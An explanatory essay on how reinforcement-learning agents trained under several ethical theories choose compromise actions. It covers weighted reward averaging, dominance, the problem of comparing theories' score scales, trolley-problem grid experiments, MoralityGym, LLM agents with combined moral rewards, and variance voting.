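# Compromise behavior in AI agents trained under multiple value systems

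## What it means for an action to be endorsed by none of an agent's value systems

Developers can train an AI agent on several value systems at once. A value system here is any single source of evaluation, such as an ethical theory written as a scoring rule, a model fitted to people's judgments, or the preferences of a group. The agent can do only one thing at a time, so some procedure has to combine the evaluations, and it sometimes picks an action that ranks first under none of them, called a compromise action. Some compromises are sensible, while others are bad according to every value system involved. Distinguishing the two requires some terms from machine learning and moral philosophy.

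Agents are usually trained under multiple value systems because people disagree about ethics. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, start from the fact that neither philosophers nor the public agree on which ethical theory is correct, so an agent trained on one theory relies entirely on a contested view. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, describe a pipeline with the same motive. Researchers collect people's judgments about moral dilemmas, infer a reward function for each person, and merge those functions into one that the agent learns from.

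### Rewards, policies and Q-values

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning, second edition* describes an agent that tries to maximize the total reward it receives while interacting with a complex, uncertain environment. At each step, the agent is in some state (a robot's position in a room, say), takes an action, and moves to a new state. A reward function assigns a number to that step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward.

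The total matters more than the next reward, because an action with no immediate payoff can open the way to a large one. The Q-value of an action captures this. It is the total future reward to expect from taking the action now and following the agent's policy from then on. With several value systems there is one Q-value for each. Ecoffet and Lehman write it, for value system i, as

Qᵢ(state, action) = the expected value of: reward now + γ × reward at the next step + γ² × reward at the step after that + …

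where all the rewards are those of value system i, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

The policy in this definition is the combined agent's policy, which no single value system controls. Suppose opening a door earns no points but leads to a choice between two items, one worth 10 points to a particular value system and the other worth 2. If the combined agent will take the 2-point item, that value system's Q-value for opening the door is 2. It would be 10 if that value system alone controlled the agent.

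### Ethical theories as scoring functions

To use an ethical theory in training, someone has to turn it into numbers. Utilitarianism, roughly, holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Deontological theories judge an act by whether it follows certain rules. A utilitarian might lie to save a life, while a deontologist with a strict rule against lying might tell the truth even if someone dies as a result. Szabo and Modgil treat each theory as a function that takes an action and returns a number, the action's choiceworthiness, which serves as the reward in training. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), the standard philosophical treatment, defines choiceworthiness as the strength of the reasons for choosing an option.

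Some moral theories don't give options numerical scores. MacAskill and colleagues allow for theories that only rank options, without any fact about how much better one is than the next, and for theories on which some options cannot be compared at all. Ecoffet and Lehman set these aside, partly because there are ways to convert a bare ranking into scores. They say more about a second mismatch, which is that philosophers usually imagine a choice between whole outcomes, whereas a reinforcement learning agent chooses small steps, each of which affects the moral choices it faces later. When an agent has a long task, it is therefore natural to compare Q-values rather than immediate scores.

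Credence is the weight given to an ethical theory, read as the probability that the theory is correct. An agent with 0.6 credence in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a deontological theory has divided all its belief between the two, so the credences sum to one. The simplest way to combine the theories is to multiply each theory's score for an action by the agent's credence in that theory, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total.

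### A compromise that costs almost nothing

Ecoffet and Lehman give a very small example in the supplement to their paper. There are two theories and three actions.

| Option | Score under theory 1 | Score under theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 |
| B | 99 | 99 |
| C | 100 | 0 |

Option C scores 100 under theory 1 and 0 under theory 2, and option A scores the reverse. Option B scores 99 under both, so it ranks second under each theory. If an agent splits its credence evenly, A and C each have an expected score of 50 and B has 99. More generally, if p is the credence in theory 1, C's expected score is 100p, A's is 100(1 − p), and B's is always 99. B therefore has the highest expected score whenever p is between 0.01 and 0.99. An agent that maximizes expected score would choose a theory's top option only if it were more than 99 percent sure of that theory.

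Ecoffet and Lehman use the example in the supplement to object to a different procedure, a lottery that draws one theory at random, with chances equal to the credences, and then does whatever that theory ranks first. The lottery can never choose B. At even credence it gives each theory an average score of 50, whereas B would give each 99. Ecoffet and Lehman call this kind of result absurd, and it is hard to disagree if the scores can be taken at face value, which requires, among other things, that a point on one theory's scale be worth a point on the other's.

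### Jackson's doctor

Frank Jackson published a case with this structure in 1991, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses it to show why a theory of moral choice under uncertainty is needed. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She can prescribe one of three drugs. The first will very likely relieve the condition without curing it. One of the other two will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot find out which is which.

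Almost everyone thinks Jill should prescribe the drug that brings partial relief, yet she knows for certain that it is not the best one for her patient. If "ought" means "ought, given all the facts", it is the only drug she can be sure she ought not to prescribe. The encyclopedia entry assigns a value of 100 to a complete cure, 90 to partial relief and −100 to death. Each of the other two drugs could either cure or kill the patient and has an expected value of 0, while the safe drug has 90. The case refutes the rule that a person in doubt should do whatever is most likely to be objectively right, because the safe drug has no chance of being objectively right.

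Her doubt is about pharmacology, and she has a single set of values. MacAskill and colleagues describe a version in which the doubt is moral. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. The whole vial would restore Anne to a welfare level of 50, or Charlotte to 100. Splitting it would bring each to 49. Susan is sure that welfare simply adds up, but she thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as a human's.

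| | If chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing | If it counts fully | Total at even credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both moral views, and each alternative is extremely wrong on one of them. The totals in the last column follow from the welfare figures in the case, which give splitting the best total for any credence in the first view between about 4 and 98 percent.

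MacAskill and colleagues argue that it can be true that Susan ought to split the drug, even though every moral view she takes seriously calls that wrong, because "ought" has two senses. The first concerns what she ought to do if a particular moral theory is true. The second concerns what she ought to do when she cannot tell which theory is true, and this may be an option that no theory ranks first. If "ought" had only one sense, anyone who concluded that Susan should split the drug would also have to conclude that both moral views are false, and they point out that people do not draw that conclusion. Some philosophers reject the second sense and hold that moral doubt makes no difference to what one ought to do.

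### Three things that "nobody endorses it" can mean

When someone complains that an agent did something none of its value systems endorses, they may mean that the action ranks first on none of them, that it is wrong according to all of them, or that it is dominated. An action is dominated when another available action scores at least as high on every value system and higher on at least one. To illustrate the differences, we can add a fourth action, D, to the 0/99/100 case, with a score of 60 on theory 1 and 80 on theory 2.

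| Action | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Nobody's first choice? | Wrong on both, if any score of 90 or more is permissible? | Wrong on both, if only the best is permissible? | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | no | no | no | no |
| B | 99 | 99 | yes | no | yes | no |
| C | 100 | 0 | no | no | no | no |
| D | 60 | 80 | yes | yes | yes | yes, by B |

No theory ranks B first, but whether B is wrong depends on which options each theory permits. For most of their book, MacAskill and colleagues call an option wrong whenever a better one is available. On that usage, an option is wrong on every theory exactly when no theory ranks it first. Ordinary morality is less strict. Szabo and Modgil mention the stranger who jumps into a stormy sea to save someone from drowning. The act is good but not obligatory, so a theory can permit staying ashore even though it ranks jumping in higher.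 An action can therefore be acceptable on every theory without being ranked first by any.

The weighted sum doesn't reflect this distinction, because it takes only scores as inputs, and B's scores are 99 and 99 wherever the line falls. To make a prohibition binding, a designer has to build it into the scores, for instance as a very large negative number, or impose it outside the sum.

Dominance is different from the other two, though easy to confuse with them. C is better than B on theory 1, and A is better than B on theory 2, but each would be disastrous on the other theory. No other single option is at least as good as B on both theories. D is dominated because B scores higher on both. If an agent picks D when B is available, we can tell that it has made an error without knowing which theory is right.

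Dominance also depends on which other options are available. Without B, D is a respectable compromise, because at even credence it totals 70 while A and C total 50 each, and neither of them beats D on both theories. So an observer who sees an agent do D needs to know all the options, not just D's scores, to tell whether the agent blundered.

A dominated action can be wrong on only one theory. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Jane is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy equally. She finds it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, which would make the dishes morally equal, but she also takes seriously the view that it does. The risotto is better on one view and worse on neither, so the foie gras is dominated, even though it ties for first place on the view Jane thinks most likely. Knowing whether any theory ranks an action first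 is therefore not enough to tell whether choosing it was a mistake.

### Why a weighted sum does not choose a dominated action

If the scores are accurate and each value system has a positive weight that stays the same for all actions, then the action with the highest weighted sum of scores is never dominated.

The proof takes a few lines. Let wᵢ be the weight of value system i and Sᵢ(x) its score for action x. Suppose that y dominates x. Then Sᵢ(y) − Sᵢ(x) is zero or more for every i, and for at least one value system, call it j, it is greater than zero. The difference between the two totals is

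w₁ × [S₁(y) − S₁(x)] + w₂ × [S₂(y) − S₂(x)] + … 

Each term in this sum is a positive weight times a number that is zero or more, so no term is negative. The term for j is strictly positive. Therefore y has a higher total than x, and x cannot have the highest total.

Ecoffet and Lehman use the same argument for a method that first rescales each theory's scores. The proof still holds because dividing all of a theory's scores by one positive number only changes that theory's weight, and the guarantee does not depend on the weights being fair. A designer could give one theory a thousand times the weight it deserves and the agent would still avoid dominated actions, though it might well neglect the other theories almost completely.

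A weighted sum never selects a dominated action, but there are also undominated actions it never selects. If B scored 40 instead of 99 on both theories in the original example, it would still beat A on theory 1 and C on theory 2, so neither would dominate it. But B's total would be 40 at any credence p, while A and C would total 100(1 − p) and 100p, the larger of which is always at least 50. B would therefore never be chosen, even though it does equally well on both theories.

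Four assumptions carry the proof, and the known failures of combined agents each break one of them.

- Every weight is positive. If Jane gave zero weight to the view that animals matter, the two dishes would tie, and nothing in the arithmetic would stop her from choosing the foie gras.
- Each value system has the same weight for every action. Szabo and Modgil let circumstances lower a theory's weight for one action and not for another, and they prove that a sum with such weights can favor an action that every theory scores lower.
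- The scores are accurate forecasts. In a task that takes several steps they have to reflect what the combined agent will really do next. With forecasts that ignored this, agents in one of Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments told a lie in preparation for a second act and then did not carry it out, which left one theory no better off than if the agent had done nothing and the other worse off.
- One decision-maker adds up the scores and acts on the total. When each theory is instead a separate learner that casts votes to get its own way, the proof does not apply. Ecoffet and Lehman note that the stable outcomes of such contests need not be efficient, meaning that some other outcome may be better for one participant and worse for none.

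### What the weights stand for

So far the weights have been probabilities, as they are for MacAskill and colleagues. At most one of the rival theories is correct, nobody knows which, and each weight measures how much confidence a theory deserves. Suppose that an agent in the 0/99/100 case has 98 percent credence in theory 1. B still has the highest expected score, 99 against 98. Compromise here works as insurance, because the agent gives up one point in the likely case to avoid losing 99 in the unlikely one. Jackson's doctor is a good model for this, because she too lacks a fact that would settle the matter.

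The weights can also be shares of a population. Szabo and Modgil mostly use them this way. For example, if half of the people prefer a deontological evaluation and half a consequentialist one, each gets 0.5. Ecoffet and Lehman move between the two readings. They define credence as the degree of belief of the agent or its designer, but they also suggest that a survey of stakeholders could set it, and at one point they ask the reader to picture it as the fraction of an electorate that favors each theory. The arithmetic is the same under both readings. But if the weights are population shares and 98 percent of people are behind theory 1, choosing B means that 98 people in a hundred give up a little so that two can avoid losing nearly everything. Whether that is right is a question of fairness between groups, which no hidden fact would settle, and majority rule would not select B.

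The weights may instead express a designer's priorities. Someone who wants a delivery robot to be both quick and quiet can give speed a weight of 0.7 and silence 0.3 without believing that speed is probably the true value, or that seven people in ten prefer it. It is hardly puzzling then that neither value system ranks the chosen action first, because the designer endorses the weighted total and never meant either system to determine the action alone.

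How a weight is interpreted matters most when someone proposes to change it. New arguments or evidence are a reason to revise a probability, a new survey is a reason to revise a population share, and a designer can revise a priority at will. These interpretations are easy to confuse. Szabo and Modgil begin with population shares, then argue that the weight of utilitarianism should fall when a robot in a burning hospital has too little time and computing power to predict consequences well, even if most people are utilitarians. That change is sensible if the weight measures how far to trust a judgment, but odd if it is a population share, because the robot's limits don't affect how many people are utilitarians.

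## Adding ethical reward functions together

A designer can use the weighted sum of the theories' scores directly as the agent's reward. This is reward averaging, and when the weights are credences, philosophers call the same rule maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Ecoffet and Lehman write the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ as

R(s, a, s′) = C₁ × W₁(s, a, s′) + C₂ × W₂(s, a, s′) + …

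where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i and Wᵢ is the choiceworthiness that theory i assigns to that step.

The learning algorithm does not have to change, because it receives this single number at each step and treats it like any other reward. If every theory discounts the future at the same rate, the expected total reward equals the credence-weighted sum of the theories' Q-values, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. If their rates differ, no single rate would suit them all. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this problem by using short episodes with no discounting.

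The learner receives only the total reward, not each theory's score. Suppose three actions have totals of −2.5, −1.5 and −2.5. The second is best, but the totals don't show whether every theory ranks it first or none does. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects to single rewards partly for this reason. It warns that combining ethical aims into one objective can hide trade-offs and create perverse incentives, and recommends keeping the objectives separate.

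### Trolley problems on a grid

Ecoffet and Lehman ran their experiments in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone intervenes. The trolley moves right each time step, and the agent can move up, down, left or right. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns onto a side track and hits whoever is there.

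The agent faces four versions of the trolley problem. In the classic one, a single bystander stands on the side track. The double trolley problem puts two people there and adds a large man, whom the agent can push in front of the trolley to stop it. Another version has a guard protecting the man, so the agent has to lie to the guard before pushing him. The last adds a "doomsday" action that harms a great many people.

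For each training episode, the program drew the number of people on the main track, X, uniformly from 1 to 10, and X did not have to be a whole number. Each training run lasted 10 million time steps. For the voting methods that are the paper's main subject, the networks received X and the credences as inputs, so a trained agent could act on any split of credence without retraining. Ecoffet and Lehman then ran one episode for each combination of 300 credence splits and 300 values of X, 90,000 in total, and mapped which action the agent took in each.

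Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once because they considered the maps qualitative. A single run cannot show how far the boundaries on a map would shift with a different random start. Some runs never settled, and for those they published the map they judged most representative of the equilibrium instead of the final one. They also say that they set the training parameters somewhat arbitrarily. These limitations matter little for reward averaging, because readers can work out the best action from the payoffs, but they are a bigger concern for the voting methods, whose outcomes are harder to calculate independently.

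### The double trolley problem

In the double trolley problem, utilitarianism counts everyone who is harmed. The deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, and it treats pushing the man as worse than diverting the trolley. That ranking follows a common view that using someone's death as a means is harder to justify than causing it as a side effect. In the last row below, c is the credence in utilitarianism.

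| | Push the man | Switch the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | −4 + 3c | −1 − c | −cX |

Utilitarianism ranks pushing first whenever X is above 1, while deontology always ranks doing nothing first. Switching is neither theory's first choice, but Ecoffet and Lehman think a method capable of compromise should pick it when the credences are close. Their maps of this problem cover only voting methods, but the payoffs are simple enough to work out what reward averaging would choose.

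Switching has a higher total than pushing when −1 − c > −4 + 3c, which simplifies to c < 0.75. It has a higher total than doing nothing when −1 − c > −cX, which simplifies to c > 1/(X − 1). With five people on the track, the agent therefore switches when its credence in utilitarianism is between 0.25 and 0.75. At a credence of 0.5, switching totals −1.5, while pushing and doing nothing each total −2.5. The lower limit falls to about 0.11 with ten people on the track and rises to 0.5 with three.

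With five people on the track, the compromise occurs for half of the possible ways to divide credence between the two theories, so it does not require finely tuned weights.

### When a middle option can win

Some middle options never win, whatever weights the designer chooses. With two theories, the designer can test a middle option by rescaling each theory's scores so that its own favorite action gets 1 and the other theory's favorite gets 0. The middle option beats both favorites under some weights exactly when its two rescaled scores add up to more than 1.

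To see why, call the gaps G₁ and G₂ and the shares f₁ and f₂. Moving from theory 1's favorite to the middle option costs theory 1 (1 − f₁)G₁ points and gains theory 2 f₂G₂ points. Moving from theory 2's favorite to the middle option costs theory 2 (1 − f₂)G₂ points and gains theory 1 f₁G₁. For the middle option to win, the weighted gain has to exceed the weighted cost in both comparisons, so

(1 − f₂)/f₁ < (C₁ × G₁)/(C₂ × G₂) < f₂/(1 − f₁).

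A ratio of weights can fall between these limits only if (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) < f₁f₂, which simplifies to f₁ + f₂ > 1.

With five people on the track, each theory has a gap of 4 points between pushing and doing nothing. Switching gains three quarters of each gap, so the shares add up to 1.5. The experiments also allow X, the number of people on the track, to be 2.2. Switching then still gains three quarters of deontology's gap but only a sixth of utilitarianism's, so the shares add up to about 0.92. In that case, reward averaging does not switch at any credence, even though neither pushing nor doing nothing dominates switching.

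A lottery between pushing and doing nothing beats switching under both theories. An agent that pushed with probability 0.2 and otherwise did nothing would average −1.96 for utilitarianism and −0.8 for deontology, compared with −2 and −1 for switching. More generally, for any number of theories and actions, an action can rank first or tie for first under some set of weights if and only if no lottery over the other actions gives every theory a higher expected score.

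Multiplying all of a theory's scores by a positive number leaves its share unchanged. Rescaling therefore cannot create or eliminate a winning middle option, but it can change the credences at which that option wins.

### Multiplying one theory's scores by ten

Suppose a designer writes deontology's scores in the double trolley problem as −40, −10 and 0 instead of −4, −1 and 0. The ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps stay the same. With five people on the track, the agent now switches when the credence in utilitarianism is between about 0.77 and 0.97.

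| Credence in utilitarianism | Choice with scores of −4, −1, 0 | Choice with scores of −40, −10, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | do nothing | do nothing |
| 0.5 | switch | do nothing |
| 0.9 | push | switch |
| 0.98 | push | push |

The two ranges do not overlap, so no credence makes both versions of the agent switch. This is because credence and scale enter the sum only as a product. An agent with equal credence in both theories and the larger deontological scores makes the same choices as an agent with the original scores and about 9 percent credence in utilitarianism. An observer therefore could not tell from the agent's choices whether its designer was nearly certain of deontology or had only assigned it larger scores.

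Ecoffet and Lehman ran an experiment of this kind on the classic trolley problem. Under utilitarianism, switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X, where X is the number of people on the track. Under deontology, doing nothing scores 0 and switching scores −1 in one version and −10 in a "boosted" version. They trained agents on both versions by reward averaging and found that the choice of scale strongly affected what the agent did. Given these payoffs, with five people on the track, the agent should switch once the credence in utilitarianism passes 0.2 in the first version, but only past about 0.71 in the boosted one. When they rescaled each theory's scores before adding them, both versions gave the same result.

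The classic problem has only two actions, and each is the best action under one of the theories, so the experiment could not have produced a compromise. It does show that scale can determine which theory's preferred action the agent takes. The double trolley calculation shows that scale also determines when the agent compromises.

### Whether the theories share a scale

Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that either scale is correct. They treat a theory as a set of preferences that meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, standard consistency conditions for choices involving risk. Such preferences fix a theory's scores only up to a choice of zero point and unit, much as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A theory doesn't determine how its unit compares with another theory's. Here the utilitarian unit is one person harmed, while the deontological unit is some measure of how far the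 agent caused the harm. Ecoffet and Lehman conclude that there is no fact of the matter about whether −1 or −10 is the right score for switching.

They also raise the main objection to this, which is that people seem to manage trade-offs between such theories, so a common scale may be hard but not impossible to find. Researchers could ask experts for scores directly, or ask what an agent should do under moral uncertainty and work backwards to the scale.

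Suppose an expert says that, in the double trolley problem, an agent with equal credence in each theory should switch when five people are on the track. If the agent adds scores, this answer allows deontology's original numbers to be multiplied by anything between one third and 3, but not by 10. A few more answers at other values of X would narrow the range further. But this method assumes that the expert's judgment works like a weighted sum, and two experts' answers might well imply different scales.

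Some pairs of theories are less open to doubts about comparability than others. Two versions of utilitarianism that disagree only about whether animals count can both use units of welfare. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest adding comparable theories together first, treating the result as one theory, and then combining it with the rest by some other method.

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) distinguishes goodness, which comes in degrees, from rightness and wrongness, which on the standard account do not. This points to a further problem, because rewards always come in degrees. A deontologist may say that pushing the man and diverting the trolley are both wrong, but whoever trains the agent has to give the two acts numerical rewards, such as −4 and −1. When the reward functions are added together, the ratio between those numbers helps determine when the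 agent pushes the man, and the designer may have invented that ratio rather than taken it from the theory.

### Making one norm nearly absolute

One response to the scale problem is to make the weights so unequal that their exact ratio hardly matters. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark of 98 trolley-style environments. It ranks moral norms by priority, scores from 0 to 1 how well an agent follows each norm, and adds up the scores with weights that fall steeply from one norm to the next. With two norms and the paper's example settings, the weights are 200 and 1.

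One of their scenarios offers nearly the same three options as the double trolley problem. If the agent does nothing, five people die. If it flips a switch, three die. If it pushes a bystander onto the track, only the bystander dies. One norm is to minimize deaths, and the other is to avoid harming someone by direct personal action.

| | Do nothing | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize deaths | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
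| Avoid personal harm | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total if avoiding personal harm has priority | 200 | 200.4 | 0.8 |
| Total if minimizing deaths has priority | 1 | 81 | 160 |

The first two rows follow from Rosen and colleagues' definitions, and the totals omit a division by 201 that does not affect the ranking. Switching ranks first when avoiding personal harm has priority, but it is not a compromise here because it ties for first on that norm, which prohibits only pushing. Doing nothing is dominated, since switching is just as good on one norm and better on the other. In Ecoffet and Lehman's version, switching gets a small penalty under deontology, and that penalty alone makes doing nothing a reasonable choice and switching a compromise. Whether an action counts as a compromise can therefore depend on a detail of how someone translated a moral rule into numbers.

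The steep weights also rule out most compromises. With two norms, a difference of 0.01 on the top norm is worth 2 points of the total, while the other norm can contribute at most 1. In longer rankings, the formula sets each weight so that a difference of 0.01 on one norm still outweighs everything the norms below it can contribute together. If actions that differ on the top norm always differ by at least 0.01, the winning action always has the highest score on that norm, and the lower norms only break ties. This suits someone who regards the top norm as close to absolute, but it makes an agent that is uncertain which norm is correct act as if it were nearly certain of one.

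Rosen and colleagues criticize earlier work for reducing moral reasoning to single rewards or yes-or-no constraints, but their overall measure is also a single weighted sum. They report each norm's score alongside it, so readers can see what the total leaves out. They use the measure to grade agents, but their software can also turn the same priorities into a cost signal for training.

### Language models trained on combined rewards

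In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a small language model, Gemma2-2b-it, to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher in that round by defecting, but both players score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. One of the rewards adds the player's own payoff to a deontological penalty of 3 points for defecting against a cooperator. After 1,000 training episodes, repeated with five random seeds, models trained on this sum cooperated and defected about equally often but kept to the norm of not defecting against a cooperator.

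Each round of the game offers only two choices, so no single action can be a compromise between self-interest and duty. The action with the higher weighted total must score higher than the other action on at least one component. Over many rounds, the mixture of cooperation and defection does look like a compromise, and the whole strategy might differ from what either component alone would have produced. But the experiment combined one moral rule with ordinary self-interest rather than two moral theories, and Tennant and colleagues leave combining several moral values in one agent to future work.

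A composite moral reward can be based on a single ethical theory. *MoralReason* (2025) trains language models on 680 ambiguous moral scenarios, with a reward that covers both the decision and the reasoning behind it. It aims to teach the models to apply a specified framework, such as utilitarianism or virtue ethics, to new cases. Both parts of the reward are based on the same framework, so they don't test what happens when frameworks conflict.

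### Five moral perspectives in one reward

In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) come closer to an agent with several moral theories. They first train an agent to do a task without any ethical reward. Then they describe each situation to the language model GPT-4o-mini and ask it to judge the available actions from five perspectives: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice ethics. Each perspective yields a set of beliefs about which actions are best, and a program merges the five sets into one reward for further training. A penalty for departing from the original policy keeps the agent doing its task.

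Because the beliefs are probabilities, all five perspectives already share a scale. However, these probabilities don't measure how much is at stake. The belief that turning left is best could be 0.9 whether the alternative would wake a baby or injure it.

Dubey and colleagues test a plain average of the beliefs, but they prefer a method that engineers use to merge readings from conflicting sensors. It measures how far each perspective's beliefs diverge from the others' and reduces the influence of those that conflict. This is sensible when a sensor is faulty, but it is harder to defend for ethical theories, because a theory loses influence where it disagrees with the majority, and the minority may be right.

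In one test task, a robot crosses an 8-by-8 grid to fetch milk. On the way, it should calm five crying babies by visiting them and avoid six sleeping babies. In the other task, a car on a five-lane road should avoid collisions, stay in its lane and rescue trapped grandmothers by driving through their positions.

Dubey and colleagues also trained agents on handwritten sums of rewards, which illustrate the scale problem. In the milk task, a reward of 1 for each crying baby and −1 for each sleeping one worked better than any other method. In the driving task, they gave 400 points for each rescue and 20 for each time step in which the car kept its lane, so one rescue was worth twenty steps of lane-keeping. This agent rescued many grandmothers but changed lanes excessively and hit other cars. The agent trained on the merged beliefs made fewer rescues and drove better. The merging method outperformed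 voting, taking the highest belief, and plain averaging on most of the secondary goals, though not on lane changes.

In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, Yaacov (2025) objects that combining scores in this way flattens moral questions, though he does not oppose compromise itself. In his example, a care robot faces a confused patient resisting essential treatment. Concern for consequences favors immediate sedation, respect for autonomy counts against it, and virtue ethics rules out harsh restraint. The robot gives a minimal dose, guides the patient gently and reassures him. Yaacov thinks an agent can find such a response only by deliberating, which may reveal considerations that nobody scored in advance.

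This is a fair criticism of any system that adds up scores for a fixed list of options, because such a system cannot choose a response that isn't on the list. The criticism is weaker against reinforcement learning, where an agent can build a new response from small steps. Yaacov's other complaint is specific to Dubey and colleagues' agent, whose moral scores affect how it pursues its goal but never whether it should pursue that goal. Adding scores together doesn't cause this problem, since a designer could include a moral score for the goal itself in the sum.

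To see how such an agent compromises, researchers would have to compare each of its actions with the action that each perspective ranked highest in the same situation. Dubey and colleagues instead compare the combined agent with agents trained on a single perspective by their average results over 50 episodes, such as the number of babies disturbed or grandmothers rescued. Two agents with similar averages can still act differently at almost every step, and an average between those of the single-perspective agents does not show that any one action was a compromise.

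Dubey and colleagues describe one kind of action that looks worse than a compromise. GPT-4o-mini sometimes identified a sleeping baby to the right and wrote that disturbing it went against its moral goals, but still recommended going right because the milk was in that direction. Going up would also have brought the robot closer to the milk, without waking the baby, so moving right was dominated on those two considerations. Dubey and colleagues attribute the mistake to the model's poor spatial reasoning, and the larger GPT-4o handled a similar prompt better.

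## Variance voting: rescaling each theory before adding

Under reward averaging, the agent's choices depend on the scale of each theory's scores. Variance voting removes this dependence by rescaling the scores so that each theory's have the same spread, then weighting them by credence and adding them. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the method for theories whose scores have no common unit, and Ecoffet and Lehman adapted it for agents that make many decisions in sequence.

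### Proportional say

The aim is for a theory's influence to depend only on the agent's credence in it, which Ecoffet and Lehman call proportional say. They imagine an electorate in which each theory's share of the voters equals its credence. Every voter has the same budget and pays the same price for votes. Credence then multiplies the votes without affecting the budgets.

The alternative, giving bigger budgets to theories with more credence, can make the agent's choice depend on how the designer divides up the theories. Suppose a vote of size v uses v² of a theory's budget, and an agent facing the trolley problem has 60 percent credence in utilitarianism and 40 percent in deontology. With budgets of 0.6 and 0.4, utilitarianism can cast a vote of about 0.77 for switching and deontology one of about 0.63 for doing nothing, so the agent switches. If the designer then splits deontology into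 two versions that agree about this case and gives each 20 percent, each can cast a vote of about 0.45. Their votes total about 0.89, so the agent does nothing. If votes are multiplied by credence instead, splitting deontology makes no difference.

### The rule

At each state, the agent has a Q-value for every action under every theory. Variance voting turns these into a choice in four steps.

1. For each theory, subtract the average of its Q-values at that state, so that better-than-average actions have positive scores and worse ones have negative scores.
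2. Divide the results by the theory's typical spread, σ. To find σ, take the variance of the theory's Q-values at each state (their average squared distance from the mean), average those variances over the states the agent encounters, and take the square root.
3. Multiply by the credence in the theory.
4. Add up the theories' results for each action and take the action with the highest total.

In symbols, theory i's vote for action a in state s is

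Vᵢ(s, a) = (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

where μᵢ(s) is the theory's mean Q-value at that state. The agent picks the action with the largest value of C₁V₁ + C₂V₂ + … . In practice, Ecoffet and Lehman add a tiny constant to the variance so that a theory that is indifferent between all actions doesn't cause a division by zero.

Subtracting the mean shifts all of a theory's scores at a state equally, so it can't change which action wins, but dividing by σ can. Variance voting is therefore a weighted sum with weights Cᵢ/σᵢ, and as long as the σs are fixed, it never selects a dominated action.

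Suppose the agent has equal credence in the two theories and only ever faces one decision, the double trolley problem with ten people on the main track. Then σ depends only on that problem's three options.

| | Push the man | Switch the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Minus the mean (−4.33) | 3.33 | 2.33 | −5.67 |
| Divided by σ (4.03) | 0.83 | 0.58 | −1.41 |
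| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Minus the mean (−1.67) | −2.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Divided by σ (1.70) | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| Total at equal credence | −0.27 | 0.49 | −0.21 |

Switching, the compromise, wins easily. Multiplying the deontological scores by ten, to −40, −10 and 0, would also multiply σ by ten, so every vote would stay the same. With ten people on the track, the agent switches whenever its credence in utilitarianism is between about 0.23 and 0.88.

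Ecoffet and Lehman trained an agent by variance voting on the grid version of this problem and found the same pattern. The agent switched when its credences in the two theories were fairly close, and it did so over a wider range of credences as the number of people at risk rose.

### Deriving the rule from vote budgets

The formula also follows from the imagined electorate if the voters' votes are restricted. Suppose an episode has n steps with k actions at each. Every voter has a budget of nk, and a vote of size v uses v² of it. Without the restriction, voters could exaggerate, for example by using the whole budget on an action they only slightly prefer. Ecoffet and Lehman prevent this by requiring votes to represent the theory's real preferences. At each state, the votes must equal the theory's Q-values minus some baseline, divided by a scale that stays the same for the whole episode.

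The voter can then choose only the baseline and the scale. The baseline affects every action equally, so it has no effect on the outcome, and the voter should choose the cheapest one. Because costs are squared, that is the mean of the Q-values. A smaller scale makes the votes larger, so the voter should shrink it until the votes use up the whole budget. This happens when

the sum, over all steps and actions, of (Q − μ)² / scale² = nk

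and solving for the scale gives the square root of the average variance, which is σ. In the table above, n is 1 and k is 3, and the squares of each theory's three votes do add up to 3.

The derivation treats the sequence of states as fixed, which Ecoffet and Lehman call a strong simplification, since votes influence where the agent goes next. It also depends on how much of the budget each vote uses. If a vote used an amount equal to its absolute size, the baseline that used the least budget would be the median, and the scale would be the average distance from the median. So the budget argument supports rescaling by some measure of spread, but it leads to variance only because each vote uses an amount equal to its square.

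### The case for equal variance

Philosophers have proposed several other measures of spread. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare them with variance and tentatively conclude that variance is best. The most familiar alternative is the range. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed equalizing it, so that every theory's best option gets the same high score and every theory's worst option gets the same low score.

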